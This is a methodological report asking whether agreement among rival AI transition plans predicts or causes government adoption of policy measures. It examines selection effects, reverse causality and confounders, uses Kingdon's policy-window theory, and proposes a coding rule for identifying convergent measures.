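# Does agreement among AI transition plans predict what governments adopt? Selection and reverse causality in the test

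## The claim being tested and three explanations for the same pattern

An AI transition plan is a published document that sets out how society should manage the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence and names actions for governments to take. Campaign groups, research institutes and individual scholars have published several since 2024. They disagree about most of the main questions, including whether AI far more capable than people is close, whether anyone could control it, and whether governments should hold back its development. But their recommendations overlap in places, and some of the shared recommendations have since become law or official policy somewhere.

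One might infer from that overlap that a policy is likely to pass if people who agree on almost nothing else about AI agree on it. A stronger claim is that it passes partly because they agree. If so, campaigners would have reason to spend their time looking for common ground with their opponents. But the evidence most people would cite fits several other explanations equally well.

In this report, a *measure* is a single government action, stated precisely enough that someone can check whether it happened. "Require developers to report serious accidents within a month" qualifies, but "regulate AI" is too vague. A *camp* is a group of authors who share assumptions and ties closely enough to count as one voice. An *endorsement* is a camp's dated public statement that a government should take a measure. *Adoption* is an official decision to put the measure into effect, anywhere from a voluntary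 commitment to a statute in force.

### The six documents

The documents at issue appeared over 21 months.

- October 2024, *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI, a campaign group, starts from the premise that superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) could wipe humanity out. It wants countries to pass laws at once that would keep anyone from building it for 20 years, then to set up international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry, and only after that to develop a science of powerful AI under human control. By 6 October a blogger, starship006 (2024), was already objecting that the plan's safety conditions were costly and that the public would probably dislike the interventions.
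- March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat AI as a matter of national security. They want rival powers to deter one another from a grab for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and to strengthen America's own economy and chip supply.
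- 3 April 2025, *AI 2027*. In this scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a fictional American company automates its own AI research while racing a Chinese rival. The story has two endings, one in which the race goes on and one in which the company slows down.
- 15 April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of an impending superintelligence. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and they want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover.
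- November 2025, a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of the calculations that training takes), to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, to track AI chips, and to restrict some research.
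- July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group behind *AI 2027* recommends a deal in which the United States and China audit each other's data centres. As the blogger Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies would go on training models under a ceiling that both countries raise together, and superintelligence would wait until about 2040.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* fits the definition of a plan badly. Its opening page describes it as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its aim. It contains no endorsements to count. It belongs on the list mainly as the forerunner of Plan A, which the same group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement of *AI 2040*.

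The six documents are also not independent of one another. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen worked on both *AI 2027* and Plan A. Larsen had earlier done research at MIRI, and Scher and colleagues thank both men for feedback on the draft treaty, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse it. It is therefore much less surprising that MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want governments to locate the world's AI chips than it would be if Narayanan and Kapoor wanted this too.

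### The simple test

A simple way to check the claim is to list every measure in every plan, keep the ones that rival camps share, and calculate the fraction of those that governments have adopted. If the plans share ten measures and governments have adopted seven of them, the rate is 70 per cent. If S is the set of shared measures and A is the set of adopted ones, the rate is |S ∩ A| / |S|. Under this test, a high rate counts as evidence that agreement predicts adoption or produces it.

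The plans do overlap, most clearly on transparency. In the text published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. In an interview for Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Scher and colleagues would begin a staged version of their treaty with confidence-building and transparency measures between states. The three documents describe incompatible futures but all include something called transparency. It is much less clear whether they propose the same measure, since a company that publishes its safety tests is doing something very different from a state that opens its data centres to a rival's inspectors.

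The test also leaves out policies on which the camps disagree, such as export controls on AI chips. Scher and colleagues begin their nonproliferation work with these controls, while Narayanan and Kapoor list them among the nonproliferation policies they think are infeasible to enforce. Yet the United States put sweeping controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, two years before the earliest of these plans. Agreement among the plans wasn't necessary for that measure, and a count restricted to shared measures would omit it.

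Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* sorts the main approaches into five families (dominance, relinquishment, immunization, standardization and coproduction) and asks what would have to be true of the world for each to work, such as how fast AI progress would have to be or how large one country's lead. It does not examine which of their measures governments adopted. A study comparing the plans with the legislative record may exist, but the plans are recent and a working paper would be easy to miss. Until such a study is found, the claim that agreement among plans predicts adoption is an inference from examples and should be weighted accordingly.

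### Three histories behind one adoption

An invented measure, the recorder rule, requires any company that trains a large AI model to keep a sealed log of the training, which a government inspector may open after an accident. Three rival camps endorse the rule in 2025, and an imaginary country enacts it in 2026. Under the simple test, one shared measure and one adoption make a perfect score, but at least three different histories could have produced this result.

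Perhaps the plans led the government to adopt the recorder rule. Nobody in the capital had thought about training logs until a legislative aide read all three plans. She noticed that rival camps wanted the same rule and told her boss that no serious group would fight it, so he introduced a bill. If none of the camps had proposed the rule, or only one had, the country would not have it.

The bolder claim depends on this history, and there is a decent argument for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should prefer policies that people with a wide range of values can accept. They point to California's attempt at an AI safety law, which united its opponents. Some were companies protecting their interests, but others, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, mostly felt that the state was overstepping its authority on grounds that convinced only those who already shared the bill's premises.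 If that diagnosis is right, a measure backed by several camps should meet less of this resistance. The first step, a politician reading the documents, does happen. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. But reading a document doesn't mean legislating on it, and *AI 2027* contained no requests for him to act on.

Or perhaps the government influenced the plans. The ministry opened a consultation on training logs in late 2024, and the authors included the rule because it was already a live proposal. Parliament would have passed it in 2026 even without their plans. This is *reverse causality*, in which the supposed effect, government interest in the measure, caused the supposed cause, the endorsements.

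In the third explanation, a separate event leads to both the endorsements and the adoption. In December 2024 an AI system in a hospital fails, patients die, and investigators cannot reconstruct how the developer trained it. Plan authors and ministers read about it in the same newspapers and independently choose the same remedy. The accident is a *confounder*, a third factor that raises both endorsement and adoption.

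A confounder can be as ordinary as low cost. Suppose there was no accident, and the recorder rule is cheap because companies keep these logs anyway. Authors with opposed views would find nothing to object to, and neither would the minister. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a class of measures in roughly these terms, including early warning systems, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protections. They call these "no regret" policies because they will help regardless of the future of AI, and they hope people with widely different beliefs can agree on them. The same property could lead both rivals to endorse such a measure and a government to pass it.

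A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose twenty measures are under discussion, ten easy and ten hard, and governments will adopt eight of the easy ones and one of the hard ones regardless of what the plans say. Rivals agree most readily on easy measures, so their plans share five of them, and governments adopt four of those five. The adoption rate is then 80 per cent for the shared measures and 33 per cent (five of fifteen) for the rest, even though agreement had no effect on adoption.

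Broad acceptability is only one part of political feasibility, so it doesn't guarantee adoption either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience because the US federal government is sclerotic and because officials find it easier to justify imposing rules on AI companies than on society at large.

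*Selection*, the process by which some measures and not others enter the plans or the analyst's sample, can distort the result under any of the three histories. Authors leave out ideas that they expect nobody to take up. Analysts remember the proposals that became law and forget the ones that died in committee. Someone who chose the plans after seeing which laws passed could also get almost any adoption rate by including plans that contained the measures that passed.

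Real cases will often mix these histories. One plan might prompt a hearing, and the hearing might prompt two more camps to endorse the measure. Their agreement would then result partly from government attention that the first plan helped create. Judging a real measure will therefore usually mean estimating how much each history contributed, which the simple test cannot do.

### Forecasting adoption and causing it

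Agreement among plans could help forecast adoption even if it has never changed a vote. In the example with twenty measures, someone who predicted that governments would adopt the five shared ones would have done well.

Testing whether agreement predicts adoption means comparing the adoption rate of measures that rivals share with the rate of those they don't. To show that agreement causes adoption, an analyst would have to compare the rate at which governments adopted the shared measures with the rate at which they would have adopted them had the rivals not agreed. Nobody can observe that second rate, so it has to be estimated from other measures that resembled the shared ones in everything except agreement, or from documents that record why officials acted.

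A compliance officer at an AI company who wants to know which rules to prepare for needs only an accurate forecast. The same is true of an investor, or a civil servant guessing what a neighbouring country will do next. But a foundation deciding whether to fund a joint statement between rival camps needs to know whether agreement causes adoption. So does a campaign group considering softening its demands to win an opponent's signature. If agreement only reflects which policies are feasible, the joint statement won't make adoption more likely, and the group will have weakened its demands for no gain.

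Reverse causality also spoils forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when the company validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it used information that came from the outcome it was supposed to predict. An analyst who counts endorsements made after a bill has started to advance is making the same mistake. Those endorsements will correlate strongly with adoption, but they will give the compliance officer no information that she couldn't have found in the parliamentary calendar.

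So even the modest claim that agreement has forecasting value holds only if the agreement comes before the government takes the measure up and predicts future laws better than publicly available information does.

### Kingdon's policy window

Choosing which dates to compare is difficult because governments seldom take up a measure at a single moment. The usual starting point is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon, which drew on several years of interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport.

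Kingdon described three streams that run through government largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. This may happen because a statistic gets worse, people complain about an existing programme, or a disaster (a "focusing event") forces the matter on them. In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, academics and lobbyists propose, criticise and recombine ideas, often for years before any politician is interested. The political stream consists of the public mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organised interests.

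A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift. For a short time, people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs can join a ready proposal to the problem and to politicians who are willing to act. He found these people both inside and outside government. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law is due to expire, and others open without warning. Windows close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, an attempt failed and nobody wants to spend more effort on it, the event that opened the window fades from memory, a sympathetic minister leaves, or no proposal was ready.

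The AI plans follow much the same reasoning. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready, and writes that the AI Futures Project released Plan A in this spirit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, but say such an agreement should be ready to implement once it does. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

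Kingdon also distinguished the agenda, the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention, from the alternatives, the specific options they consider for a subject on that list. He thought that prominent people such as presidents and members of Congress do most to set the agenda, and that less visible specialists do more to shape the alternatives. Plan authors are specialists, so if Kingdon was right, a plan is unlikely to be the reason a government turns to AI in a given year, but more likely to affect which rule it then writes. The causal claim therefore has two parts, one about timing and one about content, and the part about content seems more believable.

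Kingdon's account rules out dating a measure by asking who thought of it first. He found that ideas can come from anywhere and that tracing them back leads to an endless regress. For example, the core of Plan A is an arms control deal between the United States and China, which a Planned Obsolescence blog post about the plan, *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls "an old and simple idea". One camp endorsed the deal in this form in July 2026, but that date doesn't show where the idea came from.

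The dates worth recording are the opening of the window, the *agenda entry* (the first date on which a government body formally took the measure up, by bill, hearing, consultation or draft rule), each camp's endorsement, and adoption. The opening of the window is the easiest to forget. In the hospital example, the accident happened in December 2024. If the three camps endorsed the recorder rule in March 2025 and parliament held its first hearing on training logs in May, an analyst who compared only those two dates would conclude that the government followed the plans, when the camps and the government were both responding to the accident.

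## Why plan authors endorse measures already on the agenda

Reverse causality is a serious rival explanation only if government interest can influence what plans recommend, and it can do so in several ordinary ways. Authors select ideas that governments could act on soon. Advocates urge them to write proposals that a legislative aide can use. Joint statements leave out whatever any signatory rejects, and some recommendations back a bill that a legislature is already considering. Other habits lead authors to recommend measures that no government wants, which can hide a real effect of agreement.

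### Filtering on purpose

*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, is the clearest example of filtering measures by political feasibility. Evaluators at CFG rated more than forty possible interventions for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. Each evaluator also picked a top ten. They kept twenty, explaining that "we prioritise robust, tractable interventions" over politically challenging ones. If European governments go on to adopt many of the twenty, that will be weak evidence of CFG's influence, because the evaluators chose them partly for their chances of being adopted.

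The filter does not exclude every difficult option, though. CFG rated the first option in the body of the report, a unified framework for EU capital markets, low for tractability and high for difficulty, but also rated it very urgent.

Other filters are less direct. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a list from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives five criteria for an intervention, none of which is whether Congress would pass it. An intervention should target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never arrive. It also shouldn't disadvantage the more careful companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

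But a low-regret test selects for feasibility anyway. The regret of a measure in a given future is how much worse off people are for having adopted it than if they had picked the best option for that future. Write R(m, s) for the regret of measure m in future s, and let p(s) be the probability that a camp gives to that future. The regret that the camp expects is

Σ p(s) R(m, s) ≤ max R(m, s)

A measure's expected regret is an average over possible futures, so it can't exceed the worst-case regret, whatever probabilities a camp assigns. If the worst case is small, a camp that expects superintelligence in 2028 and one that expects nothing of the kind will both expect to lose little. Both can endorse the measure, and so can a minister. Low regret is therefore a confounder, like the low cost of training logs, and here the authors have built it into their list. But this bound covers only disagreement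 about the future. A company that has to pay for compliance may oppose a low-regret measure whichever future occurs.

Short deadlines also favour measures already on the agenda. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 leaders from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different scenarios and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 under both. With five months of the year left, the 2026 deadline ruled out most measures that need a treaty or a new agency.

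Some lists of near-term priorities don't simply follow the existing agenda. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh limits himself to steps for the next two or three years in which he has some confidence. He proposes a joint committee of Congress on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work), a register of AI chips, and a ready-made plan for refitting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. He leaves out export controls on chips because he can't tell whether they help. The controls deny China computing power, but they also encourage smuggling and a Chinese chip industry. They were already US policy, so he would have included them if he had been choosing measures because they were on the agenda.

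Marsh's test is closer to what the AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better and seeing where the story runs into trouble. This method checks whether a measure would work if a government adopted it, so a measure could pass the test with no chance of becoming law.

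Feasibility still affects the form of Marsh's proposals. He writes that Congress moves slowly, so he suggests a small committee that would last two years. For the chip register, he thinks the government could start with its intelligence agencies and its existing power to demand information under the Defense Production Act. His goals come from a theory about AI, but most of the tools he proposes are ones the US government already has.

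### What a legislative aide can use

Advocates who take AI proposals to Congress tell researchers that a busy aide won't work out the missing details of somebody else's idea and will move on to an easier one. They recommend drafting the bill, or at least a paper that names the agency, staff and budget.

This advice is sensible, but following it changes the content of a plan. Suppose the team that proposed the recorder rule tries to turn it into a bill. An aide asks which department will inspect the logs. The team calls the standards agency, the obvious candidate, and learns that officials there do not want to police companies. It then rewrites the rule so that a ministry may request the logs but not enter the building. Officials have now helped to shape the rule before its publication, but no hearing, consultation or draft rule records their involvement. Comparing the date of the endorsement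 with the date the measure entered the agenda would miss their influence.

The funding proposal from Fist and colleagues has the recommended form. They ask Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body in the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Progress had already proposed that sum with a staff of 184, and the America First Policy Institute had suggested $50–100 million. Since the agency already exists, Congress only has to decide how much to give it.

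The same advice also supports one of the better arguments that plans matter. If Kingdon was right that specialists shape the alternatives, a group that has finished text ready when a policy window opens may decide what the law says. Some of a measure's apparent feasibility would then come from the authors' own work, and an analyst who assumed that every well-drafted measure would have passed anyway would underestimate the plans' influence.

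### What survives a joint statement

Joint statements filter measures even when no signatory cares about feasibility. If signatory i would accept the set of measures Aᵢ, a statement that all n of them sign can contain only

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding a signatory can shrink the set of measures that all signatories accept but cannot enlarge it, and strong measures drop out first. Suppose each possible signatory independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a mild measure and a 40 per cent chance of accepting a strong one. With one signatory, the mild measure is a little over twice as likely to appear. With five, the mild measure has a 59 per cent chance of appearing (0.9⁵) and the strong one about 1 per cent (0.4⁵), so the mild one is nearly 58 times as likely.

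Readers of the final text see rivals agreeing, but not what they left out to reach agreement. Real signatories don't decide independently, though, and one side can accept a measure it dislikes in return for another that it wants. Bargained statements may therefore contain stronger measures than this arithmetic suggests. A joint essay by contributors to *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* about their common ground would face the same pull towards mild measures.

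A bipartisan group of senators used the same method in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which drew on a series of forums with outside participants and set out "areas of consensus" for the Senate to consider. The senators warned that their list was "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". A camp that later endorsed one of those measures was endorsing something senators had already taken up, though a camp that spoke at the forums might have helped to put the measure on the list.

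### Endorsing a bill that already exists

The most direct way for plan authors to pick up measures already on the agenda is to read the bills. The second of Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations is that Congress should legislate on how companies manage the risks of automated AI research, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. They name three bills that would deal with most of this. Members of Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

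Bills on the first three matters came before this endorsement. If one of them passes, the recommendation will match the law closely because the authors were describing the bill. The authors say that only the last matter, a duty to publish model behaviour documents, needs new legislation. It is therefore the only one of the four whose later adoption would be much evidence of the authors' foresight or influence. This assumes that they had no part in drafting the earlier bills, although think tanks often help draft legislation.

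Camps endorsed the same measure at different times, so recording one endorsement date per measure would hide the variation. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, listed whistleblower protections in April 2025, a month before the federal bill was introduced.

Some plans are written in reply to a government's request for ideas. In February 2025 the White House science office requested ideas for an AI Action Plan required by presidential order. The think tank New America replied that the plan should "preserve these areas of bipartisan continuity". The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), another reply, proposed "Building on the foundations laid during the first Trump administration". Respondents who want an administration to listen will present their ideas as extensions of its own. When the same measure appears in a reply and in the final document, the match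 could mean that officials took the suggestion, or that the respondent correctly guessed what officials were already going to write.

CFG does something similar at the European level. It writes that its options on competitiveness connect directly to the EU's existing plan for a Savings and Investment Union. Another of its options is to promote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which major AI companies had already signed.

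### Plans that ignore feasibility

Some authors choose not to consider whether their measures would pass. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, calls it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten, and the AI Futures Project claims only that it is "plausible enough to aim for". Alexander says the authors required China to behave believably, and that the section on Chinese consent was one of those they spent the most time on. But they made America wise "by narrative fiat". Plan A therefore assumes that the American government takes its advice, which is the outcome a study of adoption tries to explain.

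Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, who thinks the plan is worth pushing for although it "isn't likely to happen".

Even here, political feasibility helped determine which plan the authors chose, though it had much less influence on the measures in that plan. They considered a complete shutdown of advanced AI development and were sympathetic to the idea, but decided against recommending it, partly because, in thezvi's account of their reasoning, it would be hard to get buy-in for.

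*A Narrow Path* shows a similar split. ControlAI asked what "actually solves the problem for at least 20 years". When starship006 objected that a ban on AIs improving other AIs would be too unpopular, ControlAI replied that its wording covered only systems produced by mathematical optimisation, not most ordinary software. Another reader pointed out that this would still cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. ControlAI considered the effect on ordinary software when it drafted the definition, but it kept the ban.

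Funders can push authors further from the agenda. A framework common in the effective altruism movement, whose members fund a good deal of AI policy work, ranks problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness (how little attention they get from others). A grant-maker who gives neglectedness much weight will pay for work on measures that nobody is promoting. Some advocates also circulate lists of neglected proposals, such as minimum insurance for AI developers, and ask researchers to take them up. An author who looks for neglected measures has a reason to drop one once a government adopts it, because another endorsement adds little.

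These habits can hide a real effect of agreement. Suppose 50 measures are easy, with a 60 per cent chance of adoption, and 50 are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. Rival camps that favour neglected measures agree on 20 of the hard ones, which doubles the chance of each to 20 per cent. Governments then adopt about 4 of those 20 and about 33 of the other 80 (30 easy and 3 hard). The adoption rate is 20 per cent for the shared measures and 41 per cent for the rest, so agreement looks harmful even though it doubled the shared measures' chances. Comparing hard measures only with other hard ones would reveal the effect, if the analyst could tell which were hard.

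A count of matches between plans and adopted measures can also miss a plan's influence. Alexander says Kokotajlo meant Plan A to be a floor, so that voters could ask whether any politician's AI proposal leads somewhere as good. Suppose this pressure leads a senator to pass a modest reporting law that Plan A doesn't contain. Plan A would have helped cause the law's adoption, but the count would not include it because the plan's authors never endorsed that law. Whether this has happened is unknown, but it is one of the effects they hoped for.

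### Getting what one wants without asking

Political scientists who study lobbying have struggled with this problem for much longer. They distinguish a group's own view of its influence, its reputation for influence among others, and *preference attainment*, which is how closely policy ended up matching what the group wanted. A group can have high preference attainment even if it did nothing to bring the policy about.

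Most studies look only at groups that lobbied on the issue in question. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), an article in the *Policy Studies Journal*, surveyed leaders of interest groups in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. It gathered data on which issues the groups had mobilised on and how far leaders thought policy had met their wishes, on Covid-19 and on other subjects. It also analysed organisations that lobbied little or not at all, which gives something like a baseline.

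Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. On Covid-19 policy, business groups and economically more important sectors also did better. The researchers interpret this as structural power, in which "decision-making automatically favors some economically important interests". A government that fears unemployment may protect a large industry before its trade association asks for help.

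The survey's weak point is that it measures success by what leaders said about their own results. The head of a large association may be more inclined than others to believe that policy went her way. She may also have limited her goals to what the government was likely to grant, which is the same selection that CFG applies openly. A large organisation that lobbied little during the pandemic may still have benefited from contacts it made years earlier. Governments also spend and legislate in unusual ways during a pandemic. The survey establishes that size and reported success go together without much lobbying, but the reason is less clear.

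Plan authors mostly work at small research and campaign groups, so structural power is unlikely to explain their successes directly, but it could do so indirectly. Suppose a large AI company already publishes its safety procedures and wants the law to impose the same expense on its competitors. A government eager to please the company passes such a law. Three camps had recommended it, so all three appear influential. Counting every adopted endorsement as influence in effect assumes that the adoption rate without endorsements would have been zero. The pandemic survey doesn't provide a rate that applies to AI, but it makes zero a poor guess.

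Some survey evidence suggests that joining forces works. *Co-operation as currency* uses survey data about lobbying on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Groups that actively co-operated on an issue reported more success, and co-operation accounted for part of the advantage that richer groups had. Success again means perceived influence, and groups may prefer to form coalitions around causes that are already winning. The finding also concerns groups that worked together, while most rival AI camps have only published overlapping lists, so it is better evidence for joint campaigns than for separate plans that happen to contain the same measure.

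### Where each plan stands

The table below counts a document as written to the agenda if its authors say they chose or shaped measures to be achievable, widely acceptable or continuous with existing policy, and as written against the agenda if they say they recommend what they think is necessary regardless of its current chances of adoption. The table omits *AI 2027*, which its authors called a "descriptive forecast" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*.

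| Document | Attitude to the agenda | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CFG, *AI Preparedness* | To | "we prioritise robust, tractable interventions" |
| New America, reply to the White House | To | "preserve these areas of bipartisan continuity" |
| Federation of American Scientists, reply to the White House | To | "Building on the foundations laid during the first Trump administration" |
| Fist and colleagues, 23 recommendations | Mostly to | "Impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits"; backs pending bills |
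| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | Mostly to | Favours "no regret" policies that people with different beliefs can accept |
| Marsh, early US priorities | Unclear | Picks measures "that we're more confident in", with no test of whether they would pass |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Unclear | None |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Mostly against | "what we think should happen, not what will happen" |
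| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | Against | "actually solves the problem for at least 20 years" |
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Against | Concede that the political will doesn't exist yet |

*Superintelligence Strategy* can't be placed in the first group just because it matches existing policy. Its authors want to keep AI chips out of dangerous hands, and the United States was already restricting chip exports when they wrote. The sorting is supposed to help explain such matches, so a match can't also serve as evidence of the authors' motives.

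The sorting affects how informative an overlap between plans is. If Fist and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor both favour whistleblower protections, they may agree because the measure is easy to adopt. That explanation is less likely when MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want governments to locate the world's AI chips, since neither group was looking for easy measures, but their personal ties make this agreement less surprising. Agreement between a plan written to fit the agenda and one written to challenge it would be more informative than either case if their authors had no ties to each other.

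The labels apply to individual documents rather than camps. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), posted the day after the plan appeared, treats the plan's feasibility as a subject for further research. Within weeks, Rodriguez and Cox reported an "incremental wishlist" from the same camp that included chip tracking, whistleblower protections and more AI expertise in government, which are much closer to what Congress was already discussing. The wishlist also includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", which an analyst could score as a success whatever Washington did.

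## Defining a convergent measure

To count the measures that rival camps share, an analyst first has to turn vague wording, such as that wishlist's line on export controls, into entries that a government either did or did not carry out. She also has to judge how strongly each camp backs an entry, which authors speak for separate camps, and how many camps must back an entry for it to count. Reasonable people will make these choices differently, which can double the count.

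### A coding rule

A *convergent measure* is one that at least a stated number of rival camps endorsed by a stated date. To apply that definition, an analyst could work in this order:

1. Split each plan into measures, and write down for each one who acts, what they do, whom it applies to, and whether it would be legally binding.
2. Grade each camp's position on each measure as required, favoured, mentioned or opposed, with a separate code for measures the camp doesn't discuss.
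3. Group the authors into camps by shared staff, shared funders and co-authored texts.
4. Choose the number of camps and the cut-off date, and publish both.
5. Ask a second person to repeat the first three steps without seeing the results.
6. Only then look up what governments adopted.

For the recorder rule, the actor is a national legislature. The action is to require companies to keep a sealed training log that an inspector may open after an accident, the target is any company that trains a large model, and the rule is binding. An entry missing any of these four parts, such as "invest in AI safety" with no actor named, goes on a separate list of goals, because nobody can check whether a government adopted a goal.

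Splitting plans up like this loses context. Parikh argues that whether a policy is useful often depends on the broader plan around it. A register of AI chips could help two rivals verify a treaty or help one of them keep its lead, and camps that want it for these different reasons might disagree about the details of the bill. The analyst can recover some of this context by writing any condition into the entry, for example "a chip register, if China keeps one too". Camps that attach incompatible conditions then don't count as agreeing on the measure.

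The grades record how strongly a camp wants a government to act. A measure is "required" if the authors say governments must take it or that their plan fails without it, "favoured" if they recommend it, and "mentioned" if they describe it as an option without recommending it. The grades don't reflect legal force, since a camp can insist on a voluntary commitment or mildly favour a statute.

The code "opposed" includes authors who like a measure's aim but think it won't work. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require a ban on the largest training runs, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan", as quoted in a critical forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom*. Hendrycks and his coauthors aren't asking governments to adopt a moratorium, so they are coded "opposed".

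Camps are harder to define. Shared staff are the easiest tie to check. *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's Plan A share authors, so they count as one camp. Funders are a less reliable guide. *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), a strategy from the American research organisation RAND, was published with a list of donors that includes Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving. Another RAND study, *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, was funded from RAND's own resources. A strict funder test could therefore put two RAND documents in different camps. It could also merge groups that disagree, because a few foundations pay for a large share of AI policy work. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

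A workable compromise is to count authors who share staff or wrote a plan together as one, and to flag those who only share a funder. The analyst then repeats the count with the flagged groups merged and reports both numbers. MIRI and the AI Futures Project should also be flagged, because they have personal ties but separate staff.

The order of the steps matters because an analyst can choose among twelve versions of the test, given three possible thresholds (two, three or four camps) and four plausible cut-off dates. If she already knows which measures became law, she can settle on the version with the highest adoption rate, perhaps without noticing.

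### Coding the joint essay

In November 2025, after California had passed its frontier AI law, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and their *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland wrote the essay with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised not to find any. Carlini wrote the first draft of the essay.

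The two sides are clearly rivals. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give median arrival dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years. Five of the essay's eleven points of agreement are about what AI will be like, and the other six have some policy content. Splitting and grading those six gives twelve entries.

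| Agreement in the essay | Who acts | Binding? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in research on aligning and controlling AI | Nobody named | Unclear | Favoured |
| Don't allow current AIs autonomous control of critical systems | Nobody named | Yes | Required |
| Make developers disclose their safety measures | Legislature, by implication | Yes | Favoured |
| Have independent auditors evaluate systems during and after training | Auditors; nobody named to compel it | Unclear | Favoured |
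| Strengthen whistleblower protections | Legislature, by implication | Yes | Favoured |
| Set up safe harbours for independent researchers | Nobody named | Unclear | Favoured |
| Publish detailed reports on why developers believe their systems are safe | Developers | Unclear | Favoured |
| Build technical expertise in government | Governments | Does not apply | Favoured |
| Evaluate AI models, especially for national security | Governments | Unclear | Mentioned |
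| Help AI spread through the economy | Governments and others | No | Mentioned |
| Look out for a secret, rapid gain in AI capabilities | Governments | Does not apply | Favoured |
| Get information on capabilities, safety methods and incidents to the public quickly | Companies | Unclear | Required |

Only two entries, the disclosure duty and the whistleblower protections, come close to measures in the strict sense. Even "safe harbours" could mean either a statute that shields researchers from lawsuits or a clause in a company's terms of use, and the two would involve different actors and opponents.

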